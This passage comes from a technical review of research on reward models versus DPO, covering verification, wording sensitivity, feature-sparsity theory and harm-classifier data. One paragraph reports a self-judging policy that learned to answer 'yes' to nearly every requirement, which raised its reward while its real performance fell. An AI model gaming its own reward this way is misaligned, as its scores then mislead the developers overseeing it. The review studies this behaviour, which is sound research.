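A policy's preferences between next tokens correspond to this quantity, called a soft Q-function. Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO must therefore learn $Q$ directly from the comparisons, while a global reward model only has to learn $r$. $Q$ and $r$ determine each other, apart from a constant for each prompt, but calculating $Q$ from $r$ can be very hard.

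The evidence that the reward is simple for summarization comes from comparing models of different sizes. In best-of-N sampling, reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters selected about equally good summaries, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion. A larger policy did produce better summaries. If a small reward model selects summaries as well as a large one, the function it has to learn may be simple.

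This evidence is indirect. At the rate measured in the 2020 summarization project, enlarging a reward model from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters would raise its accuracy by about 4 points. That gain might not show up in a choice among 25 similar summaries. Other researchers reported in 2026 that larger judges do help.

### Two tests where the advantage disappeared

If online training works better because judging an output is simpler than producing one, it should lose its advantage when the two are equally complex. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by making the policy simpler and then by making the reward more complex.

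The experiment used two-word summaries to simplify the policy. With so few tokens to choose, a policy hardly has to plan ahead, and the value of each choice is close to the reward itself. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online training then raised it to 23.2%.

Online training added 1.3 points in this experiment, compared with 9.6 in the main one. The lower starting point doesn't explain the difference, because the odds of winning also rose less, by about 8% compared with 47%. But two-word summaries leave little room for variety. The researchers also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model stick to its most likely words, so many of the 25 summaries for a post may have been identical. The best and worst would then be nearly the same, and the policy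 would have little to learn from them, however simple the judging was.

To make the reward more complex, they returned to full-length summaries and replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model was given the reference. A perfect reward model would have to infer the reference for every post, and a policy that could do the same could output it as its summary. Scoring summaries should therefore be about as complex as writing them.

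| Training (1.4B parameters) | ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.354 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 0.352 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 0.358 |

The advantage of online training disappeared again, and a second offline pass did slightly better. This fits the explanation, but the reward model may simply have been inaccurate. Nobody can reliably guess the exact words of a hidden summary, and a reward model that can't tell how closely an output matches them gives a policy little useful feedback, whether or not producing a matching summary is equally hard. The researchers don't report how accurately the reward model predicted ROUGE-L scores, which would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

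The researchers also built the offline data differently, using the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model. This could have reduced the usual advantage of online training. It probably isn't the whole reason, since the GPT-4o dataset also contained the SFT model's own summaries and online training still improved the offline policy by 8.4 points.

### What the experiments leave open

All the experiments involve summarizing Reddit posts, and the largest policy that Swamy and colleagues trained with DPO had 2.8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to measure almost all the win rates and to label the training data in two of the experiments, so a bias toward some style of writing could have affected both the labels and the win rates. They did not directly measure how simple a reward or a policy was, but they suggest that mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside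 a network, might eventually make this possible.

They fairly describe their account as the one with the least evidence against it. The main experiment shows that the reward-model route can produce a better policy from the same human labels, but not why, since fresh responses, more consistent labels and incomplete offline training could all contribute. A rival account, based on the words that responses happen to share, also explains why DPO's implicit reward model generalizes worse, without assuming that judging is simpler.

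If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training should have a larger advantage on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work by AI agents. They also conclude that when judging outputs is simpler than producing them, developers with limited human preference data should use it to train a judge. Whether this advice holds for safety depends on whether harm is simple to judge, which an experiment on summaries can't show.

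### Results from other tasks

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that online training also strongly outperformed offline training on mathematics and following instructions. Policies did about as well when they generated fresh responses only occasionally as when they did so continuously, so the single round of sampling in the summarization experiment may not have been much of a handicap. The mathematics results don't raise the same puzzle, because checking a new answer to a maths problem provides information that wasn't in the original data, whereas the summarization reward model had only the old comparisons.

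Using DPO for both routes may have made the gap look smaller than it would be in ordinary RLHF, which often uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier findings that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. When researchers ran PPO on a fixed dataset, it did about as well as offline DPO. This suggests much of the advantage comes from the fresh responses and their labels, and less from the algorithm.

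Model size may matter too. *Aletheia* (2026) compares two ways of training models to judge code, DPO on a fixed dataset and GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. The gap in best-of-N scores was 23.27 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 6.65 for models with 14 billion. The two methods use different losses as well as different data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for summarization. Still, a gap measured on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters may overstate the advantage for larger models.

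*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, summarizes earlier theoretical bounds that compare a learned judge with imitation when experts solve the same problem in different ways. A policy that imitates $n$ of their solutions falls short by an amount that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the error of a judge trained on the rewards shrinks roughly as $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the bound on the judge's error falls by a factor of about 100, while the imitator's shortfall falls by at most a factor of 10. However, this judge learns from numerical rewards, not comparisons.

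In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere used a language model as the judge. It checked each response against a list of requirements, such as including a certain word, and the reward was the share of requirements it considered satisfied. Training against this reward raised scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points. The judge was a general language model, so we can't infer from this result how many human labels a judge needs.

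Dash and colleagues also had a policy judge its own responses, and trained it to respond and judge at the same time. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, while its measured reward rose. They attribute this to the model learning to answer "yes" to almost every requirement when judging, which earned it more reward without improving its responses.

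## A competing explanation based on surface wording

In the summarization experiment, the implicit reward model inside a DPO policy predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar weakness in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model from three chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one on a single preference dataset, then tested it on new comparisons from that dataset and from five others.

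On the familiar dataset, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well, with the ordinary one ahead in 52% of the tests. On the unfamiliar datasets, it was ahead in over 90%. Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit reward model lost 3% accuracy on average on the unfamiliar datasets, and 7% at most.

The weakness also affected policies. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO policy that had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and gave it two rounds of training on fresh responses. The win rate rose to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward model labelled those responses, and to 13.9% when an ordinary reward model did. Both versions trained on fresh responses, so the difference came from the choice of reward model. The experiment used only one small model.

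Lin and colleagues mention Dong and colleagues' conjecture that producing good responses is harder to learn than telling good from bad. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They argue that these models rely too much on the particular words in the training responses.

### One network, two scores

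Razin and colleagues call an ordinary reward model explicit. It can share its starting model, comparisons and loss with an implicit one, and differ only in how it computes the score. The explicit score is a weighted sum, with learned weights $u$, of the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token. The implicit score is the log-ratio from DPO:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

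The network computes the probability of each token in the response by multiplying the hidden representation just before that token by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The implicit score adds up how much more likely each response token has become, while the explicit score depends on a summary of the finished response.

### Why a synonym can lose reward

Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response, $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They hold the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only $u$ or the output matrix. For the explicit reward model, the change is

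$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score rises if the other response's representation lines up better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. The words matter only through the representation, and pretraining tends to give similar representations to responses with similar meanings.

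For the implicit reward model, the words matter directly. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so making one word more likely makes others less likely, including its synonyms. Suppose a model answers in one word whether it agrees with a statement, and a person prefers "yes" to "no". With invented starting probabilities, a small training step pushes the scores in these directions:

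| Answer | Starting probability | Push on implicit score | Push on explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | +0.65 | +2.0 |
| Certainly | 30% | −0.35 | +1.8 |
| No | 15% | −1.35 | −2.0 |
| Nope | 5% | −0.35 | −1.8 |

The last column assumes that the hidden representation is a single number for agreement, with values of 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9. The two columns of pushes use different units, so only the signs and the order within each column matter.

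The explicit reward model learns to score "certainly" higher than "nope". The implicit one lowers its scores for both words by the same amount, because the training step changes only the rows of the output matrix for "yes" and "no".

Razin and colleagues prove this for training responses of one token. Both reward models eventually fit the training comparisons perfectly. But when neither response in a test pair appeared in training, the implicit reward model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however many comparisons it was trained on. The explicit reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever the line that separates preferred from rejected training representations by the widest margin would rank it correctly. The theorem exaggerates the problem for real responses, which share many tokens. Real training also changes the representations, which the theorem treats as fixed.

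One risk of depending on representations is that an explicit reward model may pick up values that nobody expressed in the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models. Those built on Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Gemma favoured "communion" (roughly, care and relationships).

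### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked every pair with these wordings correctly. The researchers then reworded the responses, for example by pairing "My response would be certainly" with "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still got every pair right, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right.

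Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward models had learned something that made them score the wrong response higher in most cases. The wording probably contributed, since two of the four rejected wordings in training began with "My", as did both of the new agreeing responses. The result shows how much a shared word can matter, but accuracy wouldn't normally fall this far.

A more realistic experiment used 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the test responses, and added comparisons about maths and code:

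| Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths, from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Maths, from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code, from RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward models scored higher than the implicit ones on every version of UltraFeedback, but paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by about the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. On French responses, which share few words with English ones, the gap between the two kinds was only 2.9 points. If reliance on wording were the whole explanation, we would expect the gap to widen as the wording moved further from the training data.

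Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on the original test set to wording, because new responses discuss similar things in different words. If so, much of the accuracy lost to changes in wording may have been lost before any responses were paraphrased. The implicit reward models were also closer to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.

Training on maths gave clearer evidence. After training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of maths problems with right and wrong solutions, explicit and implicit reward models both got about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs right. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit models got 98.8% right and the implicit ones 51.5%. Implicit models trained on general chat had got 73.7% of the same pairs right. The maths training seems to have taught the implicit models how RewardMATH's solutions are written, although the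 two maths datasets may differ in more than wording.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the gap. It remained when the explicit reward model averaged the representations of all the response's tokens, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit one. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made little difference. They then trained a third kind of judge, in which they asked the language model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. On the paraphrased and translated responses, it averaged 66.6%, about the same as the explicit reward models and 6 points above the implicit ones. Token probabilities can therefore make a good score, and the problem seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words.

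The implicit reward models often did better on unfamiliar subjects, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Lin and colleagues, whose unfamiliar datasets covered chat, question answering and summaries but did not test maths or code.

The two papers do differ on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found almost no gap. This may be because Lin and colleagues made only one or two passes through their training data. Razin and colleagues made five passes through a small dataset, until both kinds of reward model fitted it almost perfectly, which gave the models more opportunity to memorize wording.

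Neither paper focuses on harm. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, includes a safety category. An implicit reward model from a DPO policy built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0 in that category, while an explicit one built on the same base model scored 66.4. Their training data differed, so the kind of reward model may not be the main cause of the gap.

Implicit reward models can still reduce the need for labels in another way. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that they can score each step of a solution after training only on whether whole solutions were correct, so nobody has to label the steps. But training fits only the score of the complete response, so the scores of partial responses may be less reliable.

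### Checking routes without finding any

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point once and uses only existing links. As with Sudoku, solutions are easy to check but can be very slow to find. If implicit reward models judge badly because they must also learn to generate solutions, they should be bad at judging proposed Hamiltonian cycles.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 comparisons. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering that used at least one missing link. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward models chose the valid cycle 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%. The researchers then sampled one answer per network from the policies that contained the implicit reward models. None was a valid cycle, even for networks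 in the training set.

They also prove that a model can judge responses correctly even if it rarely produces correct ones. Multiplying the starting policy's probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling is enough to make the implicit reward model rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 0.02, the factor is about 7.4. If the starting policy found a valid cycle once in a billion attempts, the new one would find at most 7.4 in a billion, but its implicit reward model would make no mistakes.

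This guarantee is too weak to be useful when margins are large. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the training loss fell below 0.04, which requires an average margin above 3. The factor then exceeds $e^{300}$, enough to make an extremely rare response nearly certain. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, which shows what ordinary training did.

One counterexample refutes the claim that an implicit reward model can't judge well until its policy can produce, but it doesn't show that learning to produce never interferes with judging. The cycle task also suits a judge that adds up scores token by token. Every invalid ordering contains a missing link, and the implicit reward model can lower the score at that step without considering what might follow. If the invalid orderings were random, about six of their ten links would be missing on average, so the judge wouldn't even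 have to check them all.

### How far the two explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues attribute the better policies from RLHF to a gap between generating and verifying. Razin and colleagues accept that this gap may be part of the reason, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately. They suggest that reliance on wording could be another reason for DPO's weaker policies. Both explanations could be right about policies, since DPO might search among too many policies and also learn too much from particular words.

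They conflict more directly over held-out comparisons. Swamy and colleagues thought better generalization couldn't be the full explanation, because the explicit reward model already did better on new comparisons from the training dataset. If new wording alone can cause errors on those comparisons, this objection is much weaker.

The two accounts may also describe the same thing. Both depend on many scoring rules fitting the same comparisons, and on training leading to different rules for the two kinds of judge. "Prefer the answer that agrees" can be a simple rule for a linear layer on top of good representations but complicated to express through the probabilities of every word that might signal agreement. The reward would then be simpler to learn, as Swamy and colleagues propose, but the policy's difficulty would come from wording rather than planning ahead.

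The tests don't clearly favour either account. The advantage of online training almost vanished for two-word summaries. This fits the planning account better, because there was little to plan but the choice of words still mattered. The advantage also vanished when the reward measured shared words. Planning could explain this, but so could wording, because relying on particular words may do less harm when the reward depends on them.

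A more direct test would add paraphrases of the existing training comparisons and keep the original labels, so it would need no new human judgements. If the implicit reward model then matched the separate reward model, its disadvantage would come mainly from seeing too few wordings. A developer could then use fewer human labels by rewriting responses automatically, without training a separate reward model.

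Such rewriting would also matter for safety, because a user can ask for spyware instructions in slang or another language. Explicit reward models may need it too, since they did almost 11 points worse in the UltraFeedback experiment when the responses were translated into French.

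## When the reward depends on few features

Both explanations suppose that a reward can be simple while the policy that earns it is complicated. To prove anything about this, one needs a measure of simplicity, and in linear models one can count features. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared RLHF and DPO this way. They gave the reward model $d_R$ features and the policy $d_P$ features, and worked out how far each trained policy falls short of the best possible average reward. Leaving out constants, coverage and the cost of the KL penalty, the shortfalls after $n$ comparisons are of order

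$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

A small $\beta$ makes the DPO term large, while a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to its starting point. Setting $\beta$ to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ best balances these effects and brings DPO's shortfall to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. For a given shortfall, the number of comparisons needed is then proportional to the number of reward features for RLHF and the number of policy features for DPO. If the reward has 100 features and the policy has 1,000, RLHF reaches a shortfall of 0.1 with 10,000 comparisons and DPO needs 100,000.

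We can't tell from these formulas whether rewards have fewer features than policies. Nika and colleagues think the two numbers could be similar when a model makes a single choice, and expect a bigger difference when it makes a sequence of choices.

They also conclude that if the numbers are equal, RLHF does better when comparisons are scarce and DPO does better when they are plentiful, since $1/n$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. I doubt this means much. With the same features and the same $\beta$, both methods fit the same logistic regression, so the difference between the formulas must come from the analysis. The DPO bound also requires a minimum number of comparisons, so it may not apply when they are scarce.

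### What follows the next token

Shi and colleagues agree that there is no difference in the simplest linear model, where the policy picks a whole response at once, but they find a difference when the policy builds its response token by token.

As in the account of Swamy and colleagues, the policy then has to learn the value of every possible continuation, while the reward model only has to score the finished response. With a reference policy, the value of what follows is

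$$v = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward still to come and the average runs over the ways the reference policy might continue.

In the spyware example, with $\beta = 1$ and the same rewards as before, suppose the reference policy follows "Sorry" with the explained refusal (reward 2) half the time and the short refusal (reward 1) the other half. The value after "Sorry" is then 1.62. After "Sure", the reference policy gives instructions (reward −1) 90% of the time and recovers with an explained refusal 10% of the time, so the value is 0.07. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by about 4.7, although neither word is good or bad in itself.

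Now suppose the reference policy recovered from "Sure" half the time. The value after "Sure" would rise to 1.36, and the odds would change by a factor of only 1.3. People's preferences and the reward model's task are the same in both cases, but the policy's task changes because it also depends on the reference policy. This affects how many comparisons are needed, because a reward that depends on few features can lead to a value that depends on many.

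### The two-token task

To prove that this can increase the amount of data needed, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which each response has two tokens and each token has $d$ features. The first token's reward depends on only $k$ of its features. The second token's reward depends on a single feature, but the first token shifts that feature up or down by an amount that can depend on all $d$ of the first token's features.

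A first token can therefore be a good choice for two reasons. It may earn reward itself, which depends on $k$ features, or it may make every possible second token worth more, which can depend on all the features. The policy's weights for the first token have to account for both reasons, but the reward model's weights only have to account for the first, so most of them are zero.

Every response in the training data repeats one token twice. The theorem fixes the second-token weights at their correct values in both models, which leaves only the first-token weights to learn. It measures the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps over the compared pairs. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the confidence level, the results are:

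| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, searching for the best $k$ features | At most $k \log d / n$ |
| Reward model, with a penalty on the size of the weights | At most $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ |
| DPO, ordinary maximum likelihood | At most $d/n$ |
| DPO, any estimator, once $n$ is of order $d^2$ | At least $d/n$ in the worst case |

The table has no entry for a reward model trained in the ordinary way. Its error would also be at most order $d/n$, by the linear bound discussed earlier, so the theorem gives it no advantage over DPO. The reward model gains only if its training method uses the fact that most of the weights are zero.

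The features of the second token already contain the shift caused by the first. A reward model uses those features, so it gets the complicated part of the value without having to learn it. The policy has the same features, but the shift raises the score of every possible second token equally, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. DPO therefore has to learn the complicated part from comparisons.

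Once the second-token weights are known, the features and the reference policy determine the shift exactly. One could calculate the shift and subtract it, leaving the same $k$ unknown weights as in the reward model, and DPO wouldn't have to learn it from comparisons. The lower bound for DPO treats the shift as unknown. In this task, DPO uses extra comparisons in place of a calculation that reinforcement learning would do without extra labels.

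Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the features and estimators for this task, and that the theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens. They argue that the underlying problem remains for longer responses, because the policy still has to learn the value of what follows.

### How large the saving is

The ratio of $d/n$ to $k \log d/n$ is $d/(k \log d)$, so the saving depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yao, He and Gastpar in which an effective reward model built on frozen features used 4.2% to 7.5% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a typical mid-sized model, has 4,096 features in its last hidden layer. With natural logarithms and constants ignored, the savings would be:

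| Share of features that matter | $k$ | Saving in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 10 | 49 times |
| 4.2% | 172 | 2.9 times |
| 7.5% | 307 | 1.6 times |
| 12% | 492 | None |

A factor of 1.6 to 2.9 is a useful saving, but the constants could easily cancel it. Just switching from natural to base-2 logarithms would reduce it to between 1.1 and 2.0. If harm depended on only ten features, the saving would be much larger, and the constants would be less likely to cancel it.

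The method behind these figures is also impractical because it has to find the best set of $k$ features, and there are more than $10^{300}$ ways to choose 172 features from 4,096.

The practical alternative adds a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Its error bound, $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$, falls more slowly than $d/n$ as comparisons accumulate. It is below $d/n$ only when $n$ is less than $d^2/(k \log d)$, which is about 11,700 comparisons at 4.2% sparsity and 6,600 at 7.5%. But the proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be of order $d^2$, or about 17 million. At that point, the bound for the practical reward model is 38 to 51 times larger than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows no advantage for a reward model trained this way wherever the lower bound for DPO holds. The practical model's bound is only an upper limit on its error, though, so a sharper analysis of the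 same method might show an advantage.

A second theorem bounds the shortfall in the policy's performance that results from these errors. With the impractical search, RLHF falls short by at most $\sqrt{d k \log d / n}$, while DPO can fall short by at least $d^2/n$ in the worst case. The RLHF bound is smaller than the DPO bound only while $n$ is below $d^3/(k \log d)$, which is 27 to 48 million comparisons at the reported sparsities. The DPO bound applies once $n$ reaches order $d^2$, or about 17 million comparisons, but its full condition includes another factor of $\log d$, which would raise that to about 140 million. Taken at face value, the two ranges of $n$ don't overlap, though they would if fewer than about 60 of the 4,096 features mattered.

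The construction shows that a policy can be harder to learn than a reward even when both have the same number of features and can represent the right answer. It doesn't show that the difference is large for real reward models.

### A test on safety comparisons

Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, using separate labels for which response was better overall and which was safer. They started from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and first trained it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from the same family of datasets. They then trained it on sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either with DPO or as a separate reward model whose output layer was replaced with one that returns a score.

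All the models got at least 85% of their training comparisons right. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward models outperformed the implicit ones on both sets of labels. This evidence is some of the most relevant so far because the labels are about safety and the number of comparisons varies.

Shi and colleagues present the result as support for their theorem, but the connection is loose. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 features in its last hidden layer, so $d^2$ is about 1.6 million, far more than 9,000. Both kinds of model were also trained under the same settings, apparently without any step that exploits sparsity, and the theorem predicts no gap in that case. Reliance on surface wording would produce the same result, since an implicit reward model trained on only 1,000 comparisons has seen few ways of phrasing a refusal. The experiment also measures only how well the models judge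 safety, not how safely the DPO policies respond.

### When direct fitting does better

A separate reward model can also make things worse. Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited comparisons and perfect training, when the only problem is that one of the models can't represent the right answer:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
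| **Policy can't** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

The equivalence theorems cover the top-left case. The paper uses a small example to prove that the gaps in the other cases can be real. We can treat the example as three answers to a question about medicine. One gives the right dose for an adult, one gives the right dose for a child, and the third mixes the two and is wrong for everyone. The first two have a reward of 1, and the third has a reward of 0. The mixed answer's features are exactly halfway between those of the other two.

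Suppose the reward model is linear and the policy can be anything. A linear model has to score the mixed answer at the average of the other two. People like the adult and child answers equally, so the best fit gives both the same score, and the mixed answer gets that score too. Because all three scores are equal, RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, with a one-in-three chance of the bad answer. DPO avoids this problem by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. With $\beta = 0.5$, it reduces the chance of the bad answer to about 6%.

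If the reward model is instead fully flexible and the policy is linear, the policy can make the mixed answer rare only by favouring one of the good answers over the other. RLHF does this, because the reward model gives the mixed answer a low reward and nothing requires the policy to offer both good ones. When the paper limits how strongly the policy can favour one answer, RLHF lowers the chance of the mixed answer from 33% to 12%. DPO fits the policy to all the preferences at once, so the comparison between the two good answers pulls it back to equal probabilities, and the chance of the mixed answer stays at 33%. Collecting new comparisons doesn't help, even when the method chooses them carefully.

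The second situation seems fairly favorable for safety. Reinforcement learning can remove a dangerous answer along with one of several acceptable ones, and losing the acceptable one matters little by comparison.

When the reward model and the policy are too limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO produce the same policy, but online DPO can do better than both. It collects new comparisons between the policy's current responses, so a model that can't get every comparison right can at least get those right. In this analysis, the new comparisons reflect true human preferences, so they would need new human labels. In the summarization experiment, a reward model supplied the labels.

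Nika and colleagues find a similar weakness in RLHF when the true reward isn't linear. If the best linear approximation is off by up to $\epsilon$ on some response, their bound for RLHF includes an extra $2\epsilon$ that more comparisons don't remove. DPO's extra error can shrink with more comparisons if developers also reduce $\beta$. This assumes that the policy class still contains the best regularized policy, so it is another case of a weak reward model and a strong policy.

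Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and its scoring layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward model was perfect, but in that test RLHF used the true reward itself, which developers never have. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak.

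A weak reward model is a realistic worry because developers often make it smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that small reward models often work acceptably in practice, and they think this is because the reward is easier to represent than the value of every next token. If they are right, a small reward model is adequate for the kinds of harm it can represent, but training it on more comparisons won't help it detect other kinds.

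### Learning from demonstrations with a simple reward

A simple reward can also help a policy that learns only from demonstrations, as the result above from Joshi and colleagues shows. Two examples show why maximum likelihood can miss this benefit.

Suppose there are two possible standards for responses to spyware requests. One accepts only refusals, and the other accepts both refusals and instructions. If all the demonstrations are refusals, they fit both standards. Maximum likelihood selects a policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. If the candidates include every policy that either standard allows, it may select one that refuses on the prompts in the demonstrations but gives instructions on new ones, because responses to new prompts don't affect the probability of the demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues prove that with only two candidate standards, such a policy can be wrong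 almost all the time, however many demonstrations there are, if most new prompts differ from the old ones.

Maximum likelihood can still fail if we consider only policies that spread their probability evenly over the acceptable answers, so that each standard has just one policy. Suppose the true standard accepts 101 answers, a false one accepts 100, and they have only one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, maximum likelihood selects the false standard, because its policy gives the answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. The resulting policy is right 1% of the time.

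In both examples, one answer satisfies every standard that fits the demonstrations, and a sensible learner would give it. When there is no such answer, a simple majority vote among the remaining standards works eventually, but the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of standards. Joshi and colleagues do much better with weighted votes:

1. Each candidate standard starts with a weight of 1.
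2. For each prompt, the learner gives the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
3. It then sees a demonstration and removes every standard that rejects it.
4. It doubles the weight of every remaining standard that would have rejected the learner's own answer.

The last step is surprising because nobody tells the learner whether its answer was wrong. The proof is short. The learner's answer had the most support, so doubling never adds more weight than was removed, and the total never rises. The true standard accepts every demonstration, so the learner never removes it, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total, the number of standards. With $2^{20}$ standards, about a million, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. For some classes of that size, the simple majority vote makes more than 500,000.

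If the demonstrator sometimes gives poor answers, a version of this method still works but needs more data. Its shortfall against the demonstrator is of order $\sqrt{\Delta \log|R|/m} + \log|R|/m$, where $|R|$ is the number of candidate rewards, $m$ is the number of demonstrations and $\Delta$ is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible reward. The first term is zero if the demonstrator is perfect.

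By this measure, a reward is never harder to narrow down than a perfect demonstrator's policy. One can turn any list of candidate policies into an equally short list of rewards, each accepting exactly the answers that one of the policies could give. But a single reward can correspond to infinitely many policies, because a policy can divide probability among several acceptable answers in any proportion.

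A reward that depends on few features shortens the list further. Suppose an answer is acceptable when a weighted sum of its 4,096 features is high enough, and each weight takes 32 bits. Specifying all the weights takes about 131,000 bits, which is also the limit on the number of mistakes. If only 4.2% of the features matter, about 6,500 bits are enough to identify them and specify their weights. If 7.5% matter, about 11,400 bits are enough. The limit on mistakes therefore falls by a factor of 20 in the first case and 11.5 in the second. This is a larger saving than in the two-token task, but it comes from counting bits and depends on how precise the weights are.

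Nobody could run the learner at this size, because it would have to keep a weight for each of about $2^{6500}$ candidates and search all possible answers for the one with the most support. Developers use maximum likelihood for SFT because it is practical, despite the worst cases in these theorems.

The learner also never has to work out which standard is true. In the spyware example, it refuses every time without determining whether giving instructions would have been acceptable. A simple reward can therefore lead to a good policy from few demonstrations without producing a good judge.

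## Training data for harm classifiers and for safe responses

The PKU-SafeRLHF experiment compared two kinds of judge, both trained on comparisons. Developers can also reduce harmful outputs by training a harm classifier to block them, or by fine-tuning the policy on examples of safe responses. If learning to judge responses takes less data than learning to produce them, the classifier should need fewer examples than the policy. The published figures are hard to compare, but if anything they suggest that classifiers need more.

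### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) turned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 into a harm classifier. They took prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had a Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing responses. In-house experts labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs, about half of them unsafe. They trained the classifier on three quarters of the pairs, about 10,500.

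They measured the classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags. A lower threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. The score below, AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gives a score of about the share of harmful items in the test set.

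| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Llama Guard's own responses | 0.953 | 0.769 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 |
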